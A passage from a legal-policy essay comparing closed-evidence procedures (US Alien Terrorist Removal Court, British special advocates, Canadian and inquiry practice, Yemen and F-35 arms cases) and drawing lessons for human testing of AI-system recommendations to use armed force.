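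A British judge cannot end a case in this way just because the excluded party knows too little. Unless Article 6 requires more disclosure, the trial continues with the secret evidence. Under the American default, the government bears the consequences of secrecy. If the same rule applied to force, an agency that could not adequately describe its evidence would not be allowed to carry out the strike.

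The exception is much less promising. The hearing continues without an approved summary if the judge finds that the person's continued presence in the United States and providing the summary would each be likely to cause serious and irreparable harm to national security, or death or serious injury. The government then tells the person only that no summary is possible.

Neither finding requires the judge to decide that the secret evidence is reliable. To find that the person is dangerous, the judge may have to rely on that evidence before anyone has challenged it. An agency that wants to strike will nearly always say that the target is dangerous, and often that an explanation would expose a source. If those two claims were enough, the exception would apply to most of the cases the rule was meant for.

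### The special attorney

Permanent residents have some further protection, because the judge must designate a special attorney to challenge the classified evidence for them. The special attorney may not reveal the evidence to the resident or the resident's other lawyers. Revealing it is a crime, and Beck (2026), in *Dispatch*, gives the minimum prison term as ten years.

It is not entirely clear when a resident becomes entitled to a special attorney. Vladeck describes the attorney as a requirement in any case against a permanent resident, while the Congressional Research Service introduces the role as part of the procedure for continuing without a summary. On the second account, the judge might decide whether a summary is good enough before the resident has a special attorney, who could read the evidence and point out what the summary leaves out.

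| | British special advocate | FISC amicus | Removal court special attorney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for | The excluded party's interests | The court | The permanent resident's interests |
| Appointment | At the law officers' discretion, though the government needs one in place to rely on secret evidence at a hearing | Required for new or significant legal questions, unless the judge finds it inappropriate | Required for permanent residents only |
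| Main task | Challenging both the secrecy and the evidence | Advising on law or technology | Challenging the truth of the evidence |
| Can stop the action | No | No | No |

Other foreigners have no special attorney. Vladeck points out that someone who has never had lawful immigration status could be deported without learning why, and only the government, the judge and any appeal judges would know the reason. He thinks the constitutional objection is strongest for people who have lived lawfully in the United States for some time but are not permanent residents. They have substantial rights to a fair procedure but nobody to challenge the secret evidence for them.

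Appeals make up for some of this. The appeal court usually has to accept the trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. But if a permanent resident lost without receiving a summary, the court may decide the facts for itself. An appeal judge then also reads the evidence, though the judge still knows no more about the resident's life than the papers contain.

### The case of Nazira Haji Zada

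The government filed its first application on 15 July 2026, against Nazira Haji Zada, a 47-year-old Afghan who had been a permanent resident since 2018. Her son and son-in-law had pleaded guilty to crimes connected with an ISIS-inspired plan for a mass shooting on election day in 2024. The government alleged that she had supported the plot and indoctrinated her children, but never charged her with a crime.

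Chief Judge Joan Ericksen did not accept the application straight away. At a private hearing the next day, she asked how Haji Zada's alleged actions fitted the parts of the law the government was using. The answers persuaded her that it "could benefit from the opportunity for more thoughtful consideration", according to the order that Vladeck quotes. She granted the application after the government supplied more material. FBI agents arrested Haji Zada in Texas on 28 July.

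Beck attended the first public hearing two days later. Ericksen had to ask the government's lawyer three times to explain the allegations in plain English before the lawyer read out most of a short unclassified summary. The lawyer also offered the defence 177 pages of other evidence. Ericksen wanted a specific reason for keeping each classified item secret.

The main dispute was over who could read those items. One of Haji Zada's two public defenders already had a security clearance. Ericksen said she would presume their office could see the classified evidence unless the government gave her a "pretty strong reason" to change her mind. The government pointed to the exception for cases without a summary. Beck could not see how that affected the lawyers' access, and Ericksen asked for a written argument.

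Ericksen's presumption went further than the special attorney provision, which bars a special attorney from sharing classified information even with the resident's other lawyers. Under her approach, the resident's own lawyers would have read the secret file, much as defence lawyers with clearance can in American criminal cases involving classified evidence. They could not have told their client what was in it, but they would have known the client's defence and remained responsible for it. *Message from Chief Judge Joan N. Ericksen* likewise says that a publicly funded lawyer in this court must have enough clearance to review classified information.

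The government refused to hand over the classified evidence unless the court ordered it to. In a motion quoted in Law & Crime's *'Pillars of due process'* (2026), the defenders complained that they would have to argue for their client's release "completely blind" to the information supporting her detention, although the judge would have read it. In the Alien Terrorist Removal Court's *Request for Public Filing* (2026), the defence also objected that the government had marked every unclassified electronic document it disclosed as confidential, so nobody could quote from them in a public filing without permission.

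On 10 August Ericksen postponed the release hearing and ordered the government to set out all the unclassified facts that it said justified the detention. The government also had to list each classified item separately and explain why showing it to the defence lawyers would endanger national security. NOTUS's *A Judge Demanded More Info From the U.S.* reports the order and shows what a lawyer can do with an allegation that is not secret.

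The Justice Department had said publicly that Haji Zada signed a contract to sell the family's house, supposedly to help pay for the plot. NOTUS found from property records that the family still owned the house. Lawyers in the earlier criminal case had argued that the claim came from messages by her son-in-law, who later told the FBI that they were untrue. She may still have signed a contract, since a sale can fall through. But these details give a lawyer several questions to ask, and nobody could have found them if the allegation had been classified.

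In the Alien Terrorist Removal Court's *Order to Confer* (2026), dated 17 August, Ericksen set a new release hearing for 27 August. Haji Zada would have to show that she was unlikely to flee and would not endanger anyone. Ericksen had found no court agency with authority to supervise her if she was released, and asked both sides to look for a federal body that could. Constitutional arguments would come later.

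On 20 August Haji Zada waived her right to challenge her detention and agreed to deportation, and Ericksen ordered her removal the same day. The only document the public saw at the time was *Order Continuing Release Hearing* (Ericksen, 2026), which postponed the hearing at the parties' request. The court released the other documents on 11 September. *Afghan woman in Texas dubbed an "alien terrorist" is deported* (CBS News, 2026) reported the Justice Department's announcement that she had left the country.

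NPR's *Alien Terrorist Removal Court deports legal US resident to Afghanistan* (2026) reports that she conceded being an "alien terrorist", on terms that prevent the use of her admission in criminal proceedings. Attorney General Todd Blanche called the case a win for the rule of law. Her concession may have been true, but we can learn little from it about whether the procedure can test evidence. She made it after more than three weeks in custody, and her lawyers said they had not been allowed to review the classified material.

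It is also uncertain whether she ever had a special attorney. As of 30 August, no title on the Alien Terrorist Removal Court's *Public Filings* list mentioned one, but some documents were still sealed and one entry was titled only "Order", so one may have been appointed. The public defenders were Haji Zada's ordinary lawyers, and the dispute over their access ended with the case.

Haji Zada's lawyers expect a judge to strike down the court as soon as someone challenges it. Vladeck wants Congress to abolish or substantially reform it, although he thinks its independent judges offer some protection that ordinary immigration proceedings lack. Haji Zada agreed to leave, which ended the only case in which a judge might have decided whether the special attorney makes the procedure fair enough.

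## Can evidence be tested for someone who cannot be consulted?

Haji Zada's lawyers wanted to read the secret file while they could still talk to their client. A British special advocate may speak freely to the excluded party only until the government serves the closed material on her. After that, she needs the court's permission to discuss the case with him or his lawyers. His lawyers can still write to her, but she can only acknowledge receiving their letters.

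### The ban and what it costs

The ban exists because an advocate's questions can reveal secret information. If she asks a man whether he has ever quarrelled with somebody called Yusuf, the man may work out that Yusuf is the informant. A careful advocate would avoid that question, but the subjects she kept returning to might still show him which part of his life interested MI5.

Once a special advocate has seen the secret evidence, she needs the court's permission to question the excluded person about it. The court notifies the government of her application so that it can object. The government therefore learns what she wants to ask, and probably which part of the evidence worries her. A judge is also unlikely to approve a question about the secret evidence if MI5 says that the question would reveal it. Special advocates have told parliamentary committees that they seldom apply for permission.

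In an invented case, Samir Daoud, a baker in Birmingham, is under a curfew because MI5 recorded him telling a friend that the wedding was on Friday and the cake would arrive at six. MI5 thinks "wedding" meant an attack. The government tells Daoud only that he helped to plan terrorism. When he meets his special advocate, he talks about his politics and his trips abroad, and has no reason to mention that his sister got married eight months ago. The advocate then reads the transcript. She can tell the judge that he may have meant a real wedding, but MI5's witness will answer that terrorists use the word as code, and she doesn't know that Daoud has a sister. If she asked him one question about the wedding, he could give her the booking for the hall and the names of eighty guests, but he would also learn that MI5 had tapped his phone.

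Special advocates can do a good deal without instructions. Those in the House of Lords case *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF and another* (2009), usually called *AF (No 3)*, endorsed an account of their work by Mr Justice Ouseley, who later reviewed closed procedures for the government. He thought that their cross-examination could usually deal with unreliable evidence, contradictions, possible innocent inferences and the overall strength of the case. But they could not supply a fact that contradicted the secret case, or offer an explanation that had not occurred to them. Daoud's advocate could guess that a wedding was the explanation. If he had said that the parcels were in the blue van, she might not have thought of an innocent explanation.

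### How much the person must be told

British judges have left the ban in place but have made the government tell the person more. They worked out how much more in cases about control orders, which the Home Secretary could impose on anyone reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. By 2009, 38 people had been subject to a control order, and seven of them had absconded.

In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. MB* (2007), the law lords disagreed about whether two men, MB and AF, had received a fair hearing. The open case against MB was a bare assertion that he could only deny. The trial judge found that the essence of the allegations against AF was in the closed material and that AF did not know what it was. Lord Bingham thought a fair hearing had an irreducible core, which neither man had received. Lord Hoffmann thought special advocates were enough in principle. The other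 three thought whether they were enough depended on the case. The Court of Appeal understood them to mean that a hearing could be fair without disclosure if the judge was sure that the person had no possible answer.

The European Court of Human Rights rejected that understanding in *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), brought by eleven men whom Britain had detained as suspected international terrorists. The court found that a special advocate could not challenge the allegations "in any useful way" unless the detainee knew enough about them to give effective instructions. It reached this conclusion even though it considered special advocates valuable and accepted that al-Qaeda had created a public emergency and that the state had strong reasons to protect its sources.

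The suspect did not have to see the evidence or learn where it came from. If the government alleged that he had attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates, he could offer an alibi or explain what he was doing there. A hearing was unfair if the open case consisted only of general assertions and the tribunal relied solely or decisively on closed material, however strong that material was. Two detainees' hearings were unfair even though the Special Immigration Appeals Commission had found that the secret evidence against one could not have an innocent explanation, and had "no doubt" about the other's involvement in terrorism.

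Nine law lords applied this rule to control orders in June 2009. The government's lawyer argued that the Strasbourg judges had not understood how much special advocates could do and were wrong about their usefulness. The special advocates stressed how much depended on telling the person the essential features of the case. All nine judges allowed the appeals, some reluctantly.

Lord Phillips, who gave the leading judgment, doubted that the old approach carried much risk of unjust results, but he supported the new rule largely because judges cannot always tell which cases are hopeless. Reasonable suspicion is a low standard, and a misunderstood fact can meet it as easily as one correctly understood. He also said that a suspect's family and friends would feel resentment if nobody explained the suspicion, and that the public should be able to see justice done rather than take it on trust.

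Hoffmann agreed with the result only because Britain had promised to follow the Strasbourg court. He thought that court's decision was wrong and might destroy the control order system. He pointed out that charges that look unanswerable rarely turn out to have an answer, though lawyers like to recall the exceptions. In his view, a legal system that tried to remove every risk of error could not protect the public.

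He may be right about ordinary trials, where the accused hears the charge and usually fails to refute strong evidence. It is much harder to know whether this holds in closed hearings, because a person who might have an answer to the allegation never hears it. Lord Hope saw force in a dissenting appeal judge's similar point that nobody can know what difference disclosure might have made.

Hope also expected the rule to be difficult to apply, because a suspect needs details to answer a specific allegation, and those details might identify the source. If that happened often, he said, everyone would have to accept that the system was unsustainable. Lady Hale had been more hopeful in 2007, when she wrote that officials under pressure tend to find they can disclose more than they first thought. The ruling led to the revocation of the control orders on AF and a second man, AE, according to *Secretary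 of State for the Home Department v AF*, a later judgment on their claims for damages. AE's order had begun with an 18-hour curfew.

Under section 8 of the 2013 Act, the government must choose between disclosing evidence and doing without it only if the judge thinks it would be safe to disclose the evidence or a summary of it. Under *AF (No 3)*, the government can face the same choice even when the judge agrees that disclosure would do harm.

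### Cases outside the rule

Two years later the Supreme Court decided in *Tariq*, the dismissed immigration officer's discrimination claim, that this minimum does not apply to every civil case. The majority's main reason was that Tariq had less to lose than someone facing prison or a curfew. The European Court of Human Rights had also accepted more secrecy in cases about surveillance and security vetting. If Tariq had an absolute right to a gist, the Home Office might have to choose between exposing a source and paying a claim it had a good defence to.

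Lord Kerr's objection to varying the standard with the kind of claim seems right as far as accuracy is concerned. A special advocate knows no more about an employee's private life than about a terrorist suspect's, and losing a job as a security risk can do lasting damage. The majority's result is easier to defend on Tariq's facts, because a discrimination claim depends largely on why the employer acted, and the employer's files and witnesses can help a special advocate examine that. They would help less if the question were whether Tariq had met someone.

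The rule does not cover deportation appeals either, because Article 6 of the European Convention does not apply to immigration decisions. Someone in Chahal's position today therefore has no guarantee under Article 6 of being told even the gist of the evidence.

### Asking the judge in Canada

In *Charkaoui v Canada* (2007), Canada's Supreme Court struck down deportation on secret evidence tested only by a judge. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote that people who may lose their liberty have to be told what they must answer. Under the special advocate law that followed, an advocate who has received the secret evidence may talk to anyone else about the proceedings only with the judge's authorisation and on the judge's conditions.

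Mohamed Harkat, an Algerian whom Canada had arrested in 2002 as a suspected al-Qaeda agent, argued that this law was still unconstitutional. In *Canada v Harkat* (2014), the Supreme Court upheld both the law and the finding against him, but said judges should allow communication liberally and refuse it only if the government shows a real, rather than speculative, risk that harmful information would come out. The person must also receive an "incompressible minimum" of disclosure. If the government cannot safely provide that much, it must withdraw the evidence, even if its case then collapses.

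The Canadian and British bans are almost the same on paper, but they differ in who has to persuade the judge. A Canadian judge might allow Daoud's advocate to ask him about the whole year's family events, because such a broad question would not reveal the phone call. She would then learn about the wedding. A British judge could approve the same question, but an advocate who expects a refusal may never propose it. Neither system would easily allow her to ask about the call itself. Lawyers for Canada's intelligence review committee managed to question complainants after reading their files, which suggests that a skilled lawyer can find safe ways to ask.

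### Would a neutral lawyer do?

A lawyer who works for the tribunal can sometimes keep talking to the people excluded from closed hearings. The Omagh Bombing Inquiry preferred this arrangement to special advocates. The inquiry is examining whether British authorities could have prevented a car bombing that killed 29 people and two unborn children in Northern Ireland in 1998. Much of the intelligence will probably have to stay secret, and most of the groups of bereaved families and survivors asked for special advocates to represent them in the closed hearings. The inquiry's chair, Lord Turnbull, refused their request in his November 2025 *Ruling on the Applications for the Appointment of Special Advocates*.

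Turnbull decided that the law gave him no power to involve special advocates. Parliament had specified who could attend inquiry hearings about intercepted communications, and special advocates were not on the list, although Parliament had provided for them in other kinds of proceedings. He concluded that Parliament had left them out deliberately, and that it would make little sense to exclude them from those hearings but admit them to the inquiry's other closed sessions.

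He would have refused even if he had found that he had the power. An inquiry investigates what happened and does not decide a dispute between parties. Its own lawyers, counsel to the inquiry, test the evidence in both open and closed hearings. The families could not give detailed instructions about documents they had never seen, and they could raise their general concerns with counsel to the inquiry just as easily. Counsel would also be free to keep talking to the families after reading the secret material.

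The families' lawyer argued that special advocates would make points that counsel to the inquiry might not think worth making. He added that, after 27 years of campaigning, the families distrusted the state and wanted somebody in the room who acted only for them. Turnbull answered that the quality of an argument matters more than having an opponent make it. He also thought that special advocates could offer the families little tangible reassurance, since they could not report anything from the closed hearings.

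The chairs of three earlier inquiries had refused similar requests. The chair of the Manchester Arena bombing inquiry pointed out that the families had no special information to contribute to the secret part of the investigation. That was less clear in the inquiry into alleged unlawful killings by British special forces in Afghanistan. The Afghan families feared severe criticism in the closed hearings and wanted someone to challenge it. The chair was confident his own counsel would test the evidence just as diligently.

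Turnbull's reasons are persuasive for Omagh, where he stressed that nobody could blame the families for the bombing. They are weaker when the secret evidence accuses the absent person. If an intelligence report describes a dead Afghan man as an insurgent, his brother may know why he was carrying a rifle, but counsel to an inquiry has no particular reason to find out. Counsel can at least ask the brother general questions.

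The Investigatory Powers Tribunal gave its own counsel a more partisan job in November 2026. The government had served Apple with a technical capability notice, an order that can require a company to change its services so that the authorities can access data. The Home Secretary would neither confirm nor deny this in public. Apple challenged the notice, and campaign groups including Privacy International brought a separate claim. The tribunal's *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) describes a hearing in three parts. Everyone could attend the open part, the campaigners had to leave for the private part, and Apple also had to leave for the closed part. In the private and closed parts, Jason Beer, counsel to the tribunal, made submissions supporting the interests of those excluded.

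The government's lawyer argued that confirming the order's existence would give "material assistance to hostile actors" (The Jerusalem Post, *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*). The judges were not persuaded. They inferred that the government had authorised briefings to the press, and it had also let Apple brief American officials (Crane, 2026, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*). The Home Office said that leak investigations had found no source but gave no details (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). The judges also noted that anyone could find out from Google's chatbot whether the order existed. They postponed deciding how much of the order's content should become public.

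So a tribunal's own lawyer can argue for absent people when the tribunal asks for it. But this dispute was about secrecy, and newspapers had already supplied most of the facts, so Beer did not need the absent people to provide evidence such as an alibi. It is also hard to tell how much difference he made, because the claimants' own lawyers had argued in open court that the notice was public knowledge, and some of the reasoning is in judgments that the public cannot read.

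The tribunal had earlier found another way to include people who could not know the facts. It planned to hear much of the case "based on assumed facts", according to Privacy International's *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders to be heard*. The lawyers could argue in public about whether such a notice would be lawful, without anyone confirming that one existed. Lawyers could test the rules for using force in the same way, well before anyone applied them to a real person. But they could not use this method to find out whether a particular man had planned an attack.

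### A target who cannot be told anything

An approver cannot tell a man that an AI system has placed him at a training camp in May and invite him to comment before a strike. He would leave, or move the people and weapons that the strike was meant to hit. Even the vaguest gist would be a warning. Arrest is different, because the police or soldiers can explain the allegation once they have him in custody and can still correct a mistake, which is impossible once a strike has killed him.

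The British cases suggest that a person with more to lose should be told more of the evidence against him. The judges in *Tariq* allowed more secrecy because the claimant had less to lose. A person facing a strike has more to lose than AF did, but he will be told less than either AF or Tariq. Hoffmann's argument that strong evidence usually turns out to be right is also weaker here, because a court can lift a curfew when new facts appear but cannot undo a strike.

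Someone testing a recommendation to use force would start in a worse position than a British special advocate, who at least talks to the excluded party before she reads the file. The tester would also lack the neutral lawyer's main advantage at Omagh, the freedom to keep talking to the families. Whoever employs her, she would need an explicit duty to look for the target's side of the story.

Part of the Strasbourg rule could still apply even though the target is told nothing. The judges wanted allegations specific enough for somebody to refute, and an approver could insist on the same from an AI system and the analysts who use it. A tester has nothing to check in a label such as "known facilitator", but if the recommendation places the target at a particular location on a particular date, she can look for evidence that he was somewhere else.

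Some of that evidence may be public. Suppose Daoud lives abroad and the recommendation is to strike a building at six on Friday, because a system has classified his call as attack planning. A tester might find that the building is a wedding hall and that his sister has posted an invitation with the same date. That would be far better evidence than the advocate's guess in the Birmingham case. But many families do not post invitations, and records in a war zone may be out of date or missing. The tester would also have to search without alerting anyone, so she could not call the hall.

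Relatives and neighbours know things that no public record contains. Turnbull quoted Lord Rodger, who said in a case about a prison investigation that relatives could sometimes describe a dead prisoner's state of mind or suggest lines of inquiry. Nobody can interview a target's sister on the morning of a strike, but people who know the area could explain in advance which families are feuding, when farmers carry weapons or how a funeral usually proceeds. An agency could record this before it has a particular target in mind, which reduces the danger of a leak.

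The weakness is that nobody knows beforehand which facts will matter. Daoud spoke to his special advocate before she read the file and still left out the wedding. Local sources can also be wrong or have enemies of their own. If the tester relies on the people who supplied the original intelligence, she may only hear the same mistake again.

The approver could also require the tester to write an innocent explanation for each important piece of evidence and list what else should be true if that explanation is correct. If Daoud was talking about a real wedding, there should be guests, a caterer and other calls about food. The agency would then have to look for those things in its own secret files as well as in public sources. This goes further than suggesting another inference in cross-examination, because somebody has to search for evidence that would support the innocent explanation. Intercepts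 that the system ignored, such as his mother's calls to the caterer, might settle whether the wedding was real.

The test would still depend on the tester's imagination. She may know nothing about local customs, or invent an explanation so general that no search could disprove it. Hardly any strike would go ahead if the approver had to refuse whenever an innocent explanation remained possible, but the test would achieve little where records are poor if the approver could ignore every explanation that lacked proof. The tester should therefore report which explanations the evidence contradicts and which she could not check, so that the approver does not mistake a failed search for proof of guilt.

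## Have these procedures changed decisions, including decisions about armed force?

Ian Macdonald, a leading immigration barrister, resigned as a special advocate in December 2004. He felt he was lending false legitimacy to indefinite detention without charge, and that any good he could do in the closed hearings did not outweigh this. Critics have made a similar objection, calling special advocates a fig leaf.

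Lord Kerr was more concerned with whether special advocates achieved anything, and wrote in *Al Rawi* that the challenge they can offer is, in the end, only theoretical and abstract. Evidence that they had won cases would count against his view, but it would not fully answer Macdonald's objection, since a few victories can make an unjust law look fairer than it is.

One detainee had already won his appeal under the law Macdonald objected to. M, a Libyan, had spent more than a year in detention when the Special Immigration Appeals Commission decided that the Home Secretary had no reasonable grounds for holding him as a suspected terrorist. The Court of Appeal refused to overturn that decision in March 2004, and Lord Woolf wrote that special advocates made it possible for detainees to achieve justice. Supporters of the system can cite the case as evidence that it worked, but critics can point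 out that M was the only detainee to win his appeal outright.

### What the figures leave out

The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) covers the year to 24 June 2025. Ministers applied for 13 declarations under the 2013 Act, and courts made 16, seven of them on applications from earlier years. Nobody applied to have a declaration revoked, and no court revoked one. Eleven of the 13 new applications arose from disputes about whether Afghans could come to Britain.

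In the ministry's table of individual cases, nine of the 13 new applications led to a declaration within the year. The other four cases are listed as "Concluded", with no declaration. Judges may have refused those applications, or the claims may have ended before anyone decided them, so the earlier numbers don't establish that judges grant whatever ministers ask for.

It is even harder to find out who won. The table lists 62 cases, 26 of them as concluded, but the outcome column gives the winner in only one entry. That entry concerns two people who sued the Northern Ireland police for wrongful arrest. A judge dismissed their claims in 2025, more than nine years after the police applied for a closed procedure.

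Another claim settled six weeks after the Defence Secretary applied for a declaration. The government may have settled because its secret evidence was weak, because its open case was weak, or because the claimant accepted a modest offer. If a special advocate finds a serious problem in a secret file and the government then pays to end the case, the public will probably never hear about the problem.

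Closed judgments also hide what special advocates do. A judge might accept half of a special advocate's arguments and still find for the government, and the public would see only that the government won. A special advocate who missed an obvious point would escape public criticism for the same reason.

The annual figures also do not show how much evidence special advocates have moved from closed to open. The ministry gives the dates of decisions about withholding material, but not how many pages or paragraphs were disclosed. Even a full count would miss anything the government disclosed at the start because it expected a challenge.

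According to the Ministry of Justice, Ouseley concluded in his 2022 review that the 2013 Act was meeting its objectives and that the fears raised in Parliament had generally not come true. He had been president of the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, so he knew far more about closed hearings than most critics do, but he was also judging a kind of procedure he had helped to run. Individual cases give better evidence than either the totals or his general verdict, and a few of them concern armed force.

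### Saudi air strikes in Yemen

Britain's arms export rules forbid a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the weapons in a serious violation of international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war. A coalition led by Saudi Arabia began bombing Houthi rebels in Yemen in March 2015, and Britain kept selling it weapons. The British group Campaign Against Arms Trade took the government to court.

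The High Court heard the case in February 2017, with about a day and a half in open court and the same in closed session. The Independent reported that the secret evidence included operational data from Saudi jets, high-resolution images, British intelligence reports and assessments of bomb damage. The judges accepted that the open evidence, much of it from the United Nations and human rights groups, strongly suggested serious breaches of the law, but they thought it was incomplete. The closed material gave "valuable additional support" to the government's decision, according to the Law Gazette, and the campaigners lost.

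CAAT appealed on both open and closed grounds, according to *Judgment handed down in CAAT appeal over the licensing of UK-produced arms* (2019), published by 1COR, the chambers of the lead special advocate, Angus McCullough. This time CAAT won, and the special advocates had supplied an important fact.

Officials at the Ministry of Defence kept a database, called the Tracker, of alleged unlawful strikes. In January 2017 the special advocates explained, in a submission the campaigners were allowed to read, that the first version of the Tracker had a box for recording whether each strike had broken humanitarian law. Nobody had ever filled it in, and later versions left it out. The Court of Appeal's judgment, published by the National Archives, confirms this account.

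The closed evidence suggested to the appeal judges that in early 2016 officials had either decided not to assess past breaches or changed their minds about doing so, and had later removed the box. No document gave a reason. The judges also saw closed evidence that such assessments could be made, and had been made, in similar situations.

Ministers had relied heavily on Saudi promises and British training. The judges pointed out that nobody could tell whether these were working without asking whether the violations had stopped. In October 2016, for example, two guided bombs hit a funeral in Sana'a attended by about 1,000 people, and the United Nations counted 132 dead. If such strikes were unlawful and continued despite the training, the training gave ministers little reason to expect Saudi conduct to improve. The court held that it was irrational for the government not even to attempt an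 assessment.

The special advocates deserve only part of the credit. The campaigners' own barrister, Martin Chamberlain, who later became the judge in *Al-Libi*, made the main argument in open court. But he also told the court that nobody had done the analysis even in secret, which would probably have been difficult to say without the special advocates' submission.

The case is a good answer to Kerr because the gap was in the government's own records, so the special advocates did not need an alibi or an innocent explanation from the campaigners. An approver could ask a tester to look for a similar gap. If an agency says its targeting system is accurate, the tester can check whether anybody recorded who was actually at the places the system had selected for earlier strikes. If nobody did, the agency has little basis for its claim.

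The exports continued after the campaigners won. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2019) explained that the campaigners had not asked for an immediate suspension, and that ministers had to make the decision again. Ministers stopped granting new licences for weapons that might be used in Yemen, but left existing licences in force. They decided to resume granting new licences in July 2020, after carrying out the assessment the court had required.

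### The second Yemen case

For the new assessment, a panel of a military lawyer, an airman and someone who understood the conflict reviewed each strike. By October 2019 the Tracker contained 486 alleged incidents, and the ministry thought 331 had probably happened. It did not have enough information to say whether the strike was lawful in about half of the credible incidents attributed to Saudi Arabia. Of the rest, it classified a small number as possible breaches and more than four times that number as unlikely to be breaches. Ministers treated the possible breaches as if proven, but found no pattern that pointed to a clear risk.

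The campaigners went back to court and lost when Popplewell and Henshaw (2023), in *Campaign Against Arms Trade v SSIT*, held that the government's approach was rational. Only the closed material identified the strikes that the ministry had classified as possible breaches, so the campaigners had to challenge the classifications without knowing which strikes they covered.

One of the strikes they relied on hit a bus in a market in Dhayan in August 2018 and killed about 43 people. The coalition's investigators said that commanders had ordered the pilot to abort, but that the order arrived too late. The judges held in public that the ministry's classification of the strike was not irrational, but discussed the details only in their closed judgment.

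McCullough, again the special advocate, could read both sets of evidence. He argued about three strikes raised by Mwatana, a Yemeni human rights group, one of which had reportedly killed at least 26 civilians in Hodeida. The coalition blamed that attack on a Houthi missile. McCullough also presented his own list of cases that he said the ministry had misclassified. The judges rejected all these arguments for reasons that remain secret.

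The judges did explain one disagreement in public. McCullough argued that the ministry should have dismissed a strike as "unlikely" to be unlawful only if there was less than a bare possibility that it was. The judges thought, probably rightly, that this would have counted nearly every strike as a breach and made the exercise useless. Even so, the ministry might have left a strike off its list of possible breaches when it thought there was a one in four chance that the strike was unlawful, and several such strikes together could be worrying. The ministry reduced this danger by looking for trends among the "unlikely" cases.

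The special advocate's silence also helped the government, perhaps unintentionally. Popplewell and Henshaw thought it notable that McCullough had read the ministry's full discussion of whether there was a pattern and had not criticised it. He may have agreed with it or thought his other points were stronger, but the campaigners could not ask him. Macdonald's fear looks more justified here than in the first case, because the judges treated that silence as support for the government. A tester who advises an approver should therefore list what she did not examine or could not judge, as well as her objections.

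McCullough also had to persuade the judges that no reasonable minister could have made the decision, which is much harder than showing that it was wrong. An approver with a veto would not have to defer to the agency in this way, and could refuse because they found the evidence unconvincing, even if others might reasonably accept it.

The 2019 ruling still stands. The government appealed it to the Supreme Court but, according to the Ministry of Justice, applied to withdraw the appeal after winning in 2023.

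### F-35 parts for Israel

In the next arms case, ministers had already accepted that there was a clear risk. In September 2024 the government suspended licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza, because it had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law. But it exempted parts for the F-35, a combat aircraft built by Britain, the United States and six other partners. British parts go into new aircraft and a shared pool of spares, and Israel can buy from both. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption.

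The main closed evidence described in public explained why Britain could not keep parts from reaching Israel without disrupting the whole programme. It referred to an agreement between the partners that Al-Haq was not allowed to read. Al-Haq argued that Britain should at least have tried to persuade the other partners to stop supplying Israel. Males and Steyn (2025) held in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* that the closed evidence showed this was unrealistic, and that ministers had considered the idea and rationally rejected it.

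The judges refused Al-Haq permission to bring the claim, mostly for reasons they gave publicly. They held that British courts could not decide whether the exports broke the treaties Al-Haq relied on, and that ministers were entitled to put the security of Britain and its allies first. A special advocate who undermined the evidence about supply might have reopened the question of alternatives, but would still have faced those legal obstacles.

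Nobody in the case tested how the government had assessed individual Israeli strikes. Chamberlain, by then the judge managing the claim, had ruled out a challenge to the government's methods in January 2025. Ministers had already reached the conclusion about Israel that Al-Haq wanted, and they maintained that the F-35 programme would outweigh the risk however serious it was. An approver can run into the same problem, because better testing of the intelligence makes no difference if someone has already decided that another interest will prevail whatever the tester finds.

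Al-Haq sought permission to appeal. The special advocates thought the closed judgment did not really affect the issues. Dingemans (2025), in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*, read that judgment himself, confirmed that it was irrelevant and dealt with the application entirely in open court. He and two other judges refused permission in November 2025. Avoiding a closed hearing was a small gain for openness, because in *Bank Mellat* the Supreme Court had held one despite similar advice from special advocates.

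### The leaked list of Afghans

Courts have also relied on a secret assessment of who might be killed. In February 2022 a British defence official accidentally emailed out a spreadsheet with the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many of whom had worked with British forces. The Ministry of Defence learned of the leak in August 2023, when someone posted part of the list on Facebook. The ministry told the High Court that the Taliban might use the list to find and kill people. In September a judge banned anyone from reporting the leak or revealing that the ban existed.

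Several news organisations already knew and opposed the ban in private hearings. They could not see all the evidence about the risk, so the court relied on special advocates to argue their side in closed session. The Ministry of Justice records that the court ordered the closed procedure in January 2024 without anyone applying for it.

Chamberlain decided in May 2024 to lift the ban. He thought the Taliban might well know about the list already, and he objected that ministers were making decisions about thousands of lives and enormous sums of money without public debate. The Court of Appeal reversed him in July, and the ban stayed in place for another year.

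The ban ended because the government changed its assessment of the risk. John Healey, the Defence Secretary, asked Paul Rimmer, a retired senior intelligence official, to review it. Rimmer concluded in 2025 that the Taliban already had plenty of other information about people who had worked for the former government and were unlikely to target someone merely for being on the list. Chamberlain lifted the ban on 15 July 2025 because the review had undermined the evidence for it.

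So the special advocates may have helped to persuade one judge, but they did not change the final result. That is understandable, because people could have died if the appeal judges had lifted the ban and been wrong. The special advocates could point to weaknesses in the ministry's assessment, but Rimmer could replace it with his own, though we don't know that his was correct. A refugee charity later gave MPs a survey in which dozens of Afghans blamed the leak for the deaths of relatives or colleagues.

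The court's caution also favoured the government, because the ministry was the side warning of deaths. Caution is harder to apply to a strike, because the agency will say that people may die if the approver refuses, and the tester may say that the wrong people will die if the approver agrees.

### Alleged killings in Afghanistan

In the most recent dispute about closed evidence of killings, the excluded party is, unusually, a man who held a senior military post in Afghanistan. A public inquiry is examining alleged unlawful killings there by British special forces, including the deaths of four Afghans in a raid in February 2011 and four more in October 2012. In the summer of 2025, the inquiry heard some evidence in sessions that even the military witnesses' security-cleared lawyers could not attend. That evidence included an account of someone being shot in the head while asleep.

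The officer, known as Witness IIA126, fears that the inquiry may criticise him based on evidence he has never heard, and that a prosecution could follow. He asked the High Court to rule that excluding his lawyers was unlawful. He and the Afghan families both have special advocates in that case.

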